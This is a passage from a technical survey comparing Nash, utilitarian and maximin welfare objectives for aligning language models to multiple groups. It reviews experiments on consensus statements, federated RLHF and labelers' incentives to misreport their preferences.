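The differences between selection rules were probably smaller than that. In another test, the 70-billion-parameter model beat a much smaller one 59% of the time, and Bakker and colleagues say selecting drafts by welfare helped by a similar amount. If choosing the best of 16 drafts over an unselected one wins only about 59% of the time, switching from one selection rule to another should matter less. Detecting a true win rate of 52% with the usual 80% power would take about 4,900 comparisons without ties, or more than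 1,200 groups answering four questions each.

The null result makes large differences between welfare functions unlikely in this setting, but small ones are still possible. But when the researchers left some people's opinions out of the prompt, those people's agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of the people whose opinions were included. The researchers warn that their UK participants may have been unusually similar, which would leave less conflict for any welfare function to resolve.

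### A lottery over statements

Several of the theoretical arguments for the Nash objective rely on lotteries, but Bakker and colleagues selected a single statement each time. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) constructs a lottery over statements that maximizes Nash welfare. It represents each person by a language model with that person's opinion in its prompt. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write exactly that statement.

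The method starts with a tree of possible statements. At each position, a base model proposes a few possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and each path through the tree is a complete statement. The method computes everyone's utility for every statement and then finds the lottery $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \sum_X p(X)\,P_i(X)$$

where $P_i(X)$ is person $i$'s utility for statement $X$. The function is concave, so standard algorithms can find the maximum. The final step turns the lottery into a rule for writing one token at a time. After any partial statement, the next token's probability is the share of the remaining lottery that belongs to statements continuing with that token. Writing this way reproduces the lottery exactly, and because the lottery maximizes Nash welfare, it lies in the core, so no coalition has an objection to it.

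The difficulty is the tree's size, since three options at each of 50 positions give about $7 \times 10^{23}$ statements. Blair and Larson propose choosing whole blocks of tokens instead of single tokens, which leaves fewer statements to consider. They prove that this can reduce the attainable Nash welfare by any factor, because it may exclude the statements that everyone values.

Measuring utility by probability also works against compromises in longer texts. Suppose two people each have a favorite statement that the other would never write, and each person's model gives a compromise 10% less probability per token than that person's favorite. After 50 tokens, the compromise has only 0.5% of the favorite's utility. The Nash lottery would then choose each favorite half the time and never choose the compromise.

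When only one statement is needed, Blair and Larson switch to the egalitarian objective. A lottery is fair before the draw, but the statement it produces may please only one side, and they argue that a consensus statement should be acceptable to everyone. They also switch from probabilities to their logarithms as the measure of utility. These are never positive, so multiplying them would make no sense. Multiplying the probabilities would work, but

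$$\log \prod_i P_i(X) = \sum_i \log P_i(X)$$

so for a single statement, the Nash choice with probabilities is the same as the utilitarian choice with log-probabilities. Here the difference between the two objectives is only a difference in how to measure utility.

One experiment tested the Nash lottery on an artificial tree with three options at each of four positions, which gives 81 statements. The people were simulated, with random preferences and adjustable polarization. For each policy, the test searched for the coalition that could gain the most by allocating its share of the probability differently. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of polarization. The single statement with the largest total utility and a uniform lottery both became more open to coalitions' objections as polarization rose. Since a theorem guarantees the result for the Nash lottery, the experiment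 mainly confirms that the implementation works. The experiment didn't include a maximin lottery.

The experiment with real language models tested only the egalitarian search. Blair and Larson used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and three issues with written opinions from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group and applies a voting procedure to them. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity under any person's model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, so lower is better. Beam search, which extends the four most promising partial statements at each step, averaged 2.87. The best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's own statements averaged 15.69.

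Beam search had an advantage here because it selects partial statements by the same kind of perplexity that the test measures. The Habermas Machine's statements came from a different language model and a process that did not aim for low perplexity. It is also uncertain how well likelihood represents agreement. On statements about abortion that 42 people had rated, likelihood predicted people's ratings better when the model had more of their written opinion, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as still somewhat low. The comparison did not include a search that optimized Nash or utilitarian welfare, so it can't show whether the egalitarian objective is the best of the three for a single statement.

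### A product of user and model welfare

*GTAlign* compared a language model trained on the product of two parties' welfare with one trained on the sum. The parties were a user and the model itself, both represented by formulas, so the experiment didn't involve two groups of people with different preferences. The user's formula gave 50% of the weight to answer quality, 20% to response length and 30% to reasoning time. The model's gave 40% to answer quality, 20% to response length and 40% to reasoning in a required format and writing out a sensible table of payoffs.

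The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. They compared four rewards: the user's welfare $U$, the model's welfare $L$, their equally weighted sum, and their geometric mean $\sqrt{UL}$ (a Cobb-Douglas function). The table shows the last two.

| Task | User: sum | User: product | Model: sum | Model: product | $\sqrt{UL}$: sum | $\sqrt{UL}$: product |
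|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| Safety | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.682 | 0.714 |

The product-trained model scored 7.2% higher on average than the best alternative for each task. On mathematics and writing, that alternative was the model trained on the user's welfare alone. Across all tasks, the product-trained model scored 8.2% higher on average than the sum-trained model. Both comparisons use $\sqrt{UL}$, which the product-trained model learned to maximize, so some advantage is unsurprising.

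Surprisingly, the product-trained model also had the larger sum on all four tasks, by between 1.5% and 12%. A model that maximized the sum could not have the smaller one, so either training on the sum fell short of the maximum, or the difference reflects variation between runs, which the published welfare scores don't show. The product-trained model also did better on the lower of the two welfares, so it would beat the sum-trained model on the sum, the product and the minimum. This is evidence that the product was easier to train on in this setup, but a developer can't use it to decide how much total welfare to give up for a more even split.

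One likely reason is that the rewards weight the user's welfare differently. When $U$ is 0.292 and $L$ is 0.626, the product counts a small improvement for the user 2.1 times as much as the same improvement for the model. Brevity and speed raise the user's welfare, and the product-trained model's total output in mathematics was 60% shorter than the sum-trained model's. Its answers also improved, from 0.419 to 0.498. A sum that gave the user's welfare about twice the weight might have had similar results, but the comparison used only equal weights and included no model trained on the minimum.

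Some of the other results depend less on the choice of welfare function. In mathematics, the product-trained model's response was better than the sum-trained model's for both parties on 106 prompts, worse for both on 35 and mixed on 196. On three datasets not used in training, its answer quality was on average 7.4% higher than that of the best alternative for each dataset. The only human ratings came from a small user study, in which three annotators gave the product-trained model an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. The study left out the sum-trained model, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the product-trained model's answers to the sum-trained model's.

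### Average and minimum rewards with survey groups

Two other studies used groups based on real survey data but did not include a Nash objective. Both used federated learning, in which each group keeps its preference data to itself and sends only reward scores to a central server. The server combines the scores and trains one shared model.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated each country in an international opinion survey as a group. For each multiple-choice question, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model either estimated how popular each answer was or ranked the answers. Each country's reward depended on how well the model's output matched its population's opinions. The server trained the model on the average reward, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive combination that gave more weight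 to countries with low rewards so far.

When the model estimated popularity and the reward was the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the average, minimum and adaptive rules gave the same results to two decimal places. The average distance was 0.05, and the distance for the worst-served country was 0.06. Ranking produced larger differences. With a score that gives more credit for placing the top answers correctly, the results were:

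| Rule used in training | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The minimum score was highest after training on the average and lowest after training on the minimum itself. The paper's discussion reports that the adaptive rule had the highest minimum score, but the figure it gives, 0.61, is the average score in the paper's table. The differences between the minimum scores are small enough to be due to chance.

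*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), by the same team, develops the adaptive rule further. It tests the rule on three small models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, and adds demographic groups from a US survey. On the international survey, the adaptive rule achieved the highest average and the highest minimum for all three models, so training on the minimum again produced a lower minimum than the adaptive rule did. Results on the US survey were more mixed. When a Llama model ranked answers, training on the minimum raised the lowest group's score slightly, from 0.285 to 0.294, but cut the average from 0.499 to 0.434. When the smallest model estimated popularity, training on the minimum gave a higher average than the adaptive rule, 0.823 against 0.780.

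Maximin's poor performance may be partly due to how these studies compute the minimum. Training uses the lowest reward on each question, but the final score averages each group's rewards over all questions before finding the lowest. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) on one question and (0, 1) on another, while a second policy gives (0.4, 0.4) on both. The first policy's lowest reward is 0 on each question, so the second does better in training. But each group averages 0.5 under the first policy and 0.4 under the second, so the first gets the higher final score. Versions of the Nash objective also differ in whether they average over questions before or after combining the groups' rewards.

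The adaptive rule has something in common with the Nash objective. It tracks each group's average reward $h_g$ over past training steps and gives the group a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. If two groups average 0.80 and 0.85, the first gets 1.65 times the weight of the second. Under the Nash objective with a disagreement point of $d$ for both groups, the ratio would be

$$\frac{0.85 - d}{0.80 - d}$$

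which is 1.06 if $d$ is 0 and 1.65 if $d$ is about 0.72. For comparison, the worst-served country scored between roughly 0.66 and 0.72 under the models before training. In this range, the adaptive rule therefore weights the groups much as a Nash objective would if it measured gains from near that starting level.

The adaptive rule only roughly resembles the Nash objective. It responds to differences between rewards, while the Nash objective responds to ratios of gains, so halving every reward would reduce the rule's weight ratio from 1.65 to 1.28. The rule also switches to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. Its success is a reason to test the Nash objective on the same surveys, but doesn't show that the Nash objective would succeed there.

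The groups in these surveys may also disagree too little for the objectives to produce clearly different results. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier study that the international survey may be relatively easy to align across groups. In the later study, when the models estimate popularity, the average and minimum scores under the adaptive rule differ by less than 0.02 on the international survey, and by about 0.03 on the US survey for the two larger models. With scores this close, a geometric mean measured from zero would be almost identical to the average.

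Other attempts to train on Nash-style objectives don't fill the gap. Xiong and Singh left the Nash case out of their tests of MOPO, and Lu and Jiang tested bargaining over individual training steps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried Nash-style weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. It set each objective's weight as

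$$\omega_i \propto \frac{1}{V_i(s) - n_i + \delta}$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the estimated future reward on objective $i$ from state $s$, $n_i$ is a low reference value and $\delta$ keeps the calculation stable. The paper reports that nonlinear combinations like this one consistently made performance worse, because they conflict with the clipping that PPO uses to keep each update small. These weights can change at every state the policy passes through. A developer who instead keeps one slowly changing weight per group across all prompts may avoid the problem, though the experiment didn't test that.

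### Nash welfare as a score

*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses Nash welfare only to evaluate finished policies. Its method, CurriPO, trains simulated robots for populations of 12 and 100 scripted users, who each prefer a certain way of moving, such as a particular speed. It trains on one user's reward at a time and saves each resulting policy as a possible starting point for another user. In the end, each user gets the saved policy that scores best under that user's reward model. The users never have to share a policy, so the method avoids the conflict that the Nash objective is meant to resolve.

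The experiments covered 16 settings, combining four robot tasks, the two population sizes, and feedback with or without errors. CurriPO had the highest Nash welfare in all 16 and the highest minimum in 15. The table compares it with two other methods for 100 users who preferred different running speeds and gave feedback without errors. One method trains a separate policy for each user from the same starting point, and the other, inverse preference learning, learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

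| Method | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurriPO | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.235 |
| Separate training | 0.352 | 0.196 | 0.001 |
| Inverse preference learning | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.075 |

Separate training has a higher average than inverse preference learning but does worse on the other two scores, because it leaves some users with almost nothing. CurriPO's minimum is high partly because each stage trains for the least satisfied user among those whom some saved policy already serves reasonably well.

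The geometric mean becomes less sensitive to any one person as the population grows. If one user's satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the geometric mean falls by 40% with 12 users but by only 6% with 100. A large population can therefore have a high Nash score even when a few people get almost nothing, so the minimum is a useful check.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how language models act in two-player games and defines a good outcome by the sum, the minimum or the Nash product of the players' payoffs. The three measures largely agree, so the main results use only the sum. They can differ in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. For example, the payoffs might be 3 each if both swerve, 2 and 4 if only one does, and 0 each if they crash. The sum is then 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, but the minimum and the product are higher when both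 swerve (3 against 2, and 9 against 8).

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to choose whose feedback to collect next, based on how well the data already represent each type of user. It then trains a policy on the resulting comparisons. Better results from this method would support collecting data more fairly, but they wouldn't show that a policy should maximize Nash welfare.

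Scoring policies by Nash welfare requires choosing a zero point for utility, just as optimizing for it does. *GT-HarmBench* measures each player's payoff relative to the lowest payoff in the game, while Kim and Choi multiply satisfaction levels directly. This choice can change which policy scores highest. When researchers publish each group's utility along with a combined score, readers can check whether the ranking holds under a different zero point or welfare function.

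## Can a group gain by misreporting its preferences?

The experiments so far treated everyone's stated preferences as their true ones. But a group that knows how the developer will combine the reports may get a model it likes better by lying.

This example reuses responses A, B and C, with gains of (9, 1), (6, 3) and (3.5, 3.5) over the reference policy. Group 1 reports its preferences honestly, group 2 may misreport its own, and the model can randomize. The table shows group 2's true gain under each objective, where maximin maximizes the smallest reported gain.

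| Group 2's reported gains from A, B and C | Nash | Utilitarian | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 1, 3, 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Everything times ten: 10, 30, 35 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Baseline 2.5 too high: −1.5, 0.5, 1 | 3.35 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B too low: 1, 1.5, 3.5 | 2.55 | 1 | 3.5 |
| A and B too low: −3, 1.5, 3.5 | 3.41 | 3 | 3.5 |

### Lies about scale, baseline and shape

As before, group 2 gains nothing under the Nash objective by multiplying all its rewards by ten. The same misreport helps it under the utilitarian objective but hurts it under maximin, where a group can gain by understating its rewards. If group 1 divided its rewards by ten, maximin would switch from C to A, and group 1 would gain 9 instead of 3.5.

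A group can gain under the Nash objective by overstating its baseline. If group 2 overstates the value of the reference policy to it by 2.5 units, A appears to leave the group worse off than the reference policy and is excluded. The products of the two groups' gains become 3 for B and 3.5 for C, so a developer who must pick a single response picks C, which group 2 prefers. If lotteries are allowed, the model gives C 70% of the time and B otherwise. According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the best-known bargaining solutions all give a party more when its own disagreement payoff rises, so this weakness is not specific to the Nash objective.

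Nothing changes if group 2 exaggerates its baseline by less than 1.8 units, but an exaggeration of 2.8 to 3.5 units gets it C every time. Beyond 3.5 units, no policy seems to help group 2, so the developer keeps the reference policy and group 2 gains nothing. Computing the baseline from group 2's reward model isn't enough to prevent the lie, because group 2 can overrate the reference policy's responses when it compares them with others.

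The utilitarian objective ignores baselines, as does maximin when it uses utilities instead of gains. In this example, overstating its baseline helps group 1 more under maximin on gains than under Nash. If it overstates its baseline by 2.5, its true gain rises from 3.5 to 5.58 under maximin, but only from 6 to 6.5 under Nash.

A group can also misreport how much it prefers one response to another. If group 2 understates only its gain from B, the Nash objective replaces B with a lottery between A and C, and group 2 is worse off than if it had reported honestly. To benefit, it must also understate its gain from A. The table's last row shows such a report, calculated as 1.5 times group 2's true gains minus half of group 1's, so group 2 needs to know group 1's preferences.

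Some lies of this kind don't change the order of the group's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a country bargaining with the European Union over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If the country's utility is $\sqrt{t}$ and the Union's is $1-t$, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/3. If the country claims that its utility is $t$, the tariff rises to 1/2. With the square root, the country gets most of its utility from a small tariff, so the Nash solution sets a lower one. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that such distortions can also arise by accident, when someone fits numerical utilities to comparisons.

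### How much a lie can gain

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study rules that divide a budget among options based on which ones each voter approves. A voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to options they approve. The researchers measure how much a voter can gain by lying, as the ratio of the voter's utility from lying to their utility from voting honestly. Dividing probability among a model's responses is the same problem.

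In one example, two of seven people approve only option a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. Under maximin and the Nash objective, the person who approves b and c can gain by pretending to approve only b, because c still gets a share from the vote of the person who approves only c. The lie raises the liar's utility from 0.50 to 0.67 under maximin and from 0.33 to 0.43 under the Nash objective. The utilitarian rule gives everything to a, so this person gets nothing either way. With approval votes, lying never helps under the utilitarian rule, because nobody can exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option, but the rule can leave a minority with nothing.

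Aziz and colleagues prove that a voter can at most double their utility by lying under the Nash objective, while under maximin the worst-case gain grows in proportion to the number of options. The Nash proof uses proportional fairness, which implies that the ratios of voters' utilities after the lie to their utilities before it sum to at most $n$. One voter's report can lower the product of the other $n-1$ utilities by a factor of at most $e$, so the other voters' ratios sum to more than $n-2$. The liar's ratio must therefore be less than 2.

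In simulations with 100 voters and ten options, every case under Nash and at least 97% of cases under maximin had at least one voter who could gain by misreporting their preferences. The largest gain by any voter averaged 11% to 18% under Nash and 73% or 74% under maximin.

The proof allows much richer preferences than approvals, but it requires all reported utilities to be nonnegative. Gains over a reference policy can be negative, and then the limit fails. Suppose each of three groups has a favorite response that is worth 1 to it and 0.01 to each of the others. If everyone is honest, the model gives each response a third of the time, and each group gains 0.34. If group 1 claims that the other two responses are worth nothing to it, its true gain rises only to 0.35. If it claims that each would leave it 100 units worse off than the reference policy, the model always gives group 1's favorite,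 and group 1 gains 1. A group would find it hard to misreport its preferences this extremely through a limited number of comparisons, but could do so easily by submitting its own reward model.

Zhong and colleagues add a constant $C_0$ that keeps every value positive, so the limit applies to their version of the objective. This is a weak guarantee, though, because if rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$ and $C_0$ is at least $3M$, no policy could more than double any group's value anyway.

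### Splitting a group in two

When every group has one factor in the product, a group can gain influence by registering as several groups. Suppose one group values only response X and another only Y. The model gives each response half the time. If the second group splits in two, the product becomes $x \cdot y \cdot y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the two responses, and Y's share rises to two thirds.

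A group doesn't always gain by splitting. With A, B and C, the Nash choice is still B if group 2 splits in two. If it splits into three, the model gives C 30% of the time, and if it splits into five, the model always gives C. A plain sum over groups is more sensitive here, since splitting group 2 in two is enough to move the choice from A to B. Splitting doesn't affect maximin, because copies of a group don't change the smallest gain.

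A developer can remove the advantage by making each group's exponent its share of the population. If group $g$ has share $w_g$ and splits into parts with shares $w_a$ and $w_b$ and the same preferences, then

$$w_a \log(\text{gain}_g) + w_b \log(\text{gain}_g) = w_g \log(\text{gain}_g)$$

and the objective is unchanged. The cost falls on small groups. If group 2 is 10% of the population in the example with A, B and C, the Nash choice becomes A, and group 2 gains 1 instead of 3. It still can't end up below its baseline.

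Size-based exponents also give groups a reason to overstate their size, so the developer needs a count that doesn't come from the groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses population shares to limit the damage from lying. If a fraction $w$ of the population shares a favorite response, the model may give that response with probability at most $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$, whatever these people report. With $\gamma_1 = 1$, a tenth of the population can never get its favorite more than 10% of the time, while with $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ the cap is 55%. This limits how overrepresented a group can become, but its members may still gain by lying.

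### The conflict between truthfulness and welfare

A method is strategyproof if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on human comparisons can be strategyproof. In the paper's model, each of $k$ labelers has a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The developer chooses $n$ comparisons for each labeler. A dishonest labeler picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would, hoping for a policy that scores well under the labeler's true weights.

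Neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm is strategyproof. In an example for the utilitarian version, response a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 0 to labeler 2. The algorithm chooses a if both labelers report honestly. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike a feature of a, so that a appears to be worth 0 to them, the algorithm chooses b instead.

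These counterexamples are for the sum and the minimum, but the utilitarian one also works against the product. If the disagreement point is zero and lotteries are allowed, the lie moves the Nash policy from always giving a to giving each response half the time. This raises Labeler 1's utility by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625, which is half the gain from the same lie under the sum.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single liar can reduce average welfare to almost nothing under the pessimistic utilitarian algorithm. In their example, everyone except labeler 1 values response a highly, while labeler 1 benefits slightly from response b. Response b also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. When labeler 1 claims to care about that feature enormously, the algorithm switches to b. For these two responses, the lie only multiplies labeler 1's reward, so a Nash objective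 with one factor per person and a disagreement point of zero would give b probability $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of labelers, whether or not labeler 1 lied.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best average welfare in the worst case. The proof builds on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one voter or only chooses between two fixed options. Randomized rules can mix these two types. Suppose each person has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and everyone values the same second choice at nearly 1. Following one person produces total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice produces almost $k$.

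The limit also applies to Nash welfare measured from zero. In the worst cases, the compromise gives everyone nearly 1, so its geometric mean is also nearly 1. The strategyproof method's geometric mean can't exceed its arithmetic mean, which is about $1/k$.

### A median instead of an average

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept approximate truthfulness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

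1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that person's comparisons (the MLEs, or maximum likelihood estimates), with a confidence set around each estimate.
2. For every combination of weights in the confidence sets, take the median weight for each feature across labelers.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable of these medians.

Using the median of the reported weights instead of the average removes most of the benefit of exaggerating. If three people's weights on brevity are −1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the third person reports 50, the average rises from −0.1 to 16.4 while the median stays at 0.2.

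The extra assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. The most anyone can gain by lying is then of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\kappa$ is larger if the person's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average welfare is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only. Both parts of the assumption behind this result are hard to meet with a language model. A response can't usually be made much shorter without losing detail, and with thousands of features and a handful of groups, the term $\sqrt{d/k}$ is too large to guarantee anything.

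Using the median also removes the Nash objective's protection for minorities. With exact estimates and independent features, the policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so the majority decides every feature and a consistent 30% minority could lose on all of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF approaches a similar issue-by-issue vote in the limit where labelers can misstate which response they prefer but not how strongly.

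Another approach is to charge groups for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that pay a company to train a shared model on the sum of their rewards. Each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the rest of the objective, so a group that overstates its preferences pays at least as much extra as it gains. Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group. The method requires the objective to be a sum, and Sun and colleagues say it doesn't extend to Nash welfare or maximin.

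### Do people actually do this?

Sun and colleagues tested two lies on Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. A simulated group either overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other group. Without payments, both lies raised the group's reward. The experiment shows that lying can benefit a group when training maximizes a sum of the groups' rewards. It doesn't show that people lie, because the groups were reward models for criteria such as harmlessness and humor, and the researchers chose the lies.

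*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but this is also a theoretical argument about incentives. Studies of real annotators have documented a different problem, that stated preferences can be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

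Inconsistent or inattentive answers can bias a reward model even when nobody intends to steer it. They also make elaborate strategies by individuals seem less likely, because the profitable lies about shape require knowing what other groups want and answering consistently over many comparisons. An organized group could coordinate its members' answers, and a group that submits its own reward model could alter the numbers directly. Such groups would also have a reason to lie, so a developer who works with them should verify their sizes and check their claims about the baseline against other evidence, such as how often their members choose to use the reference model.
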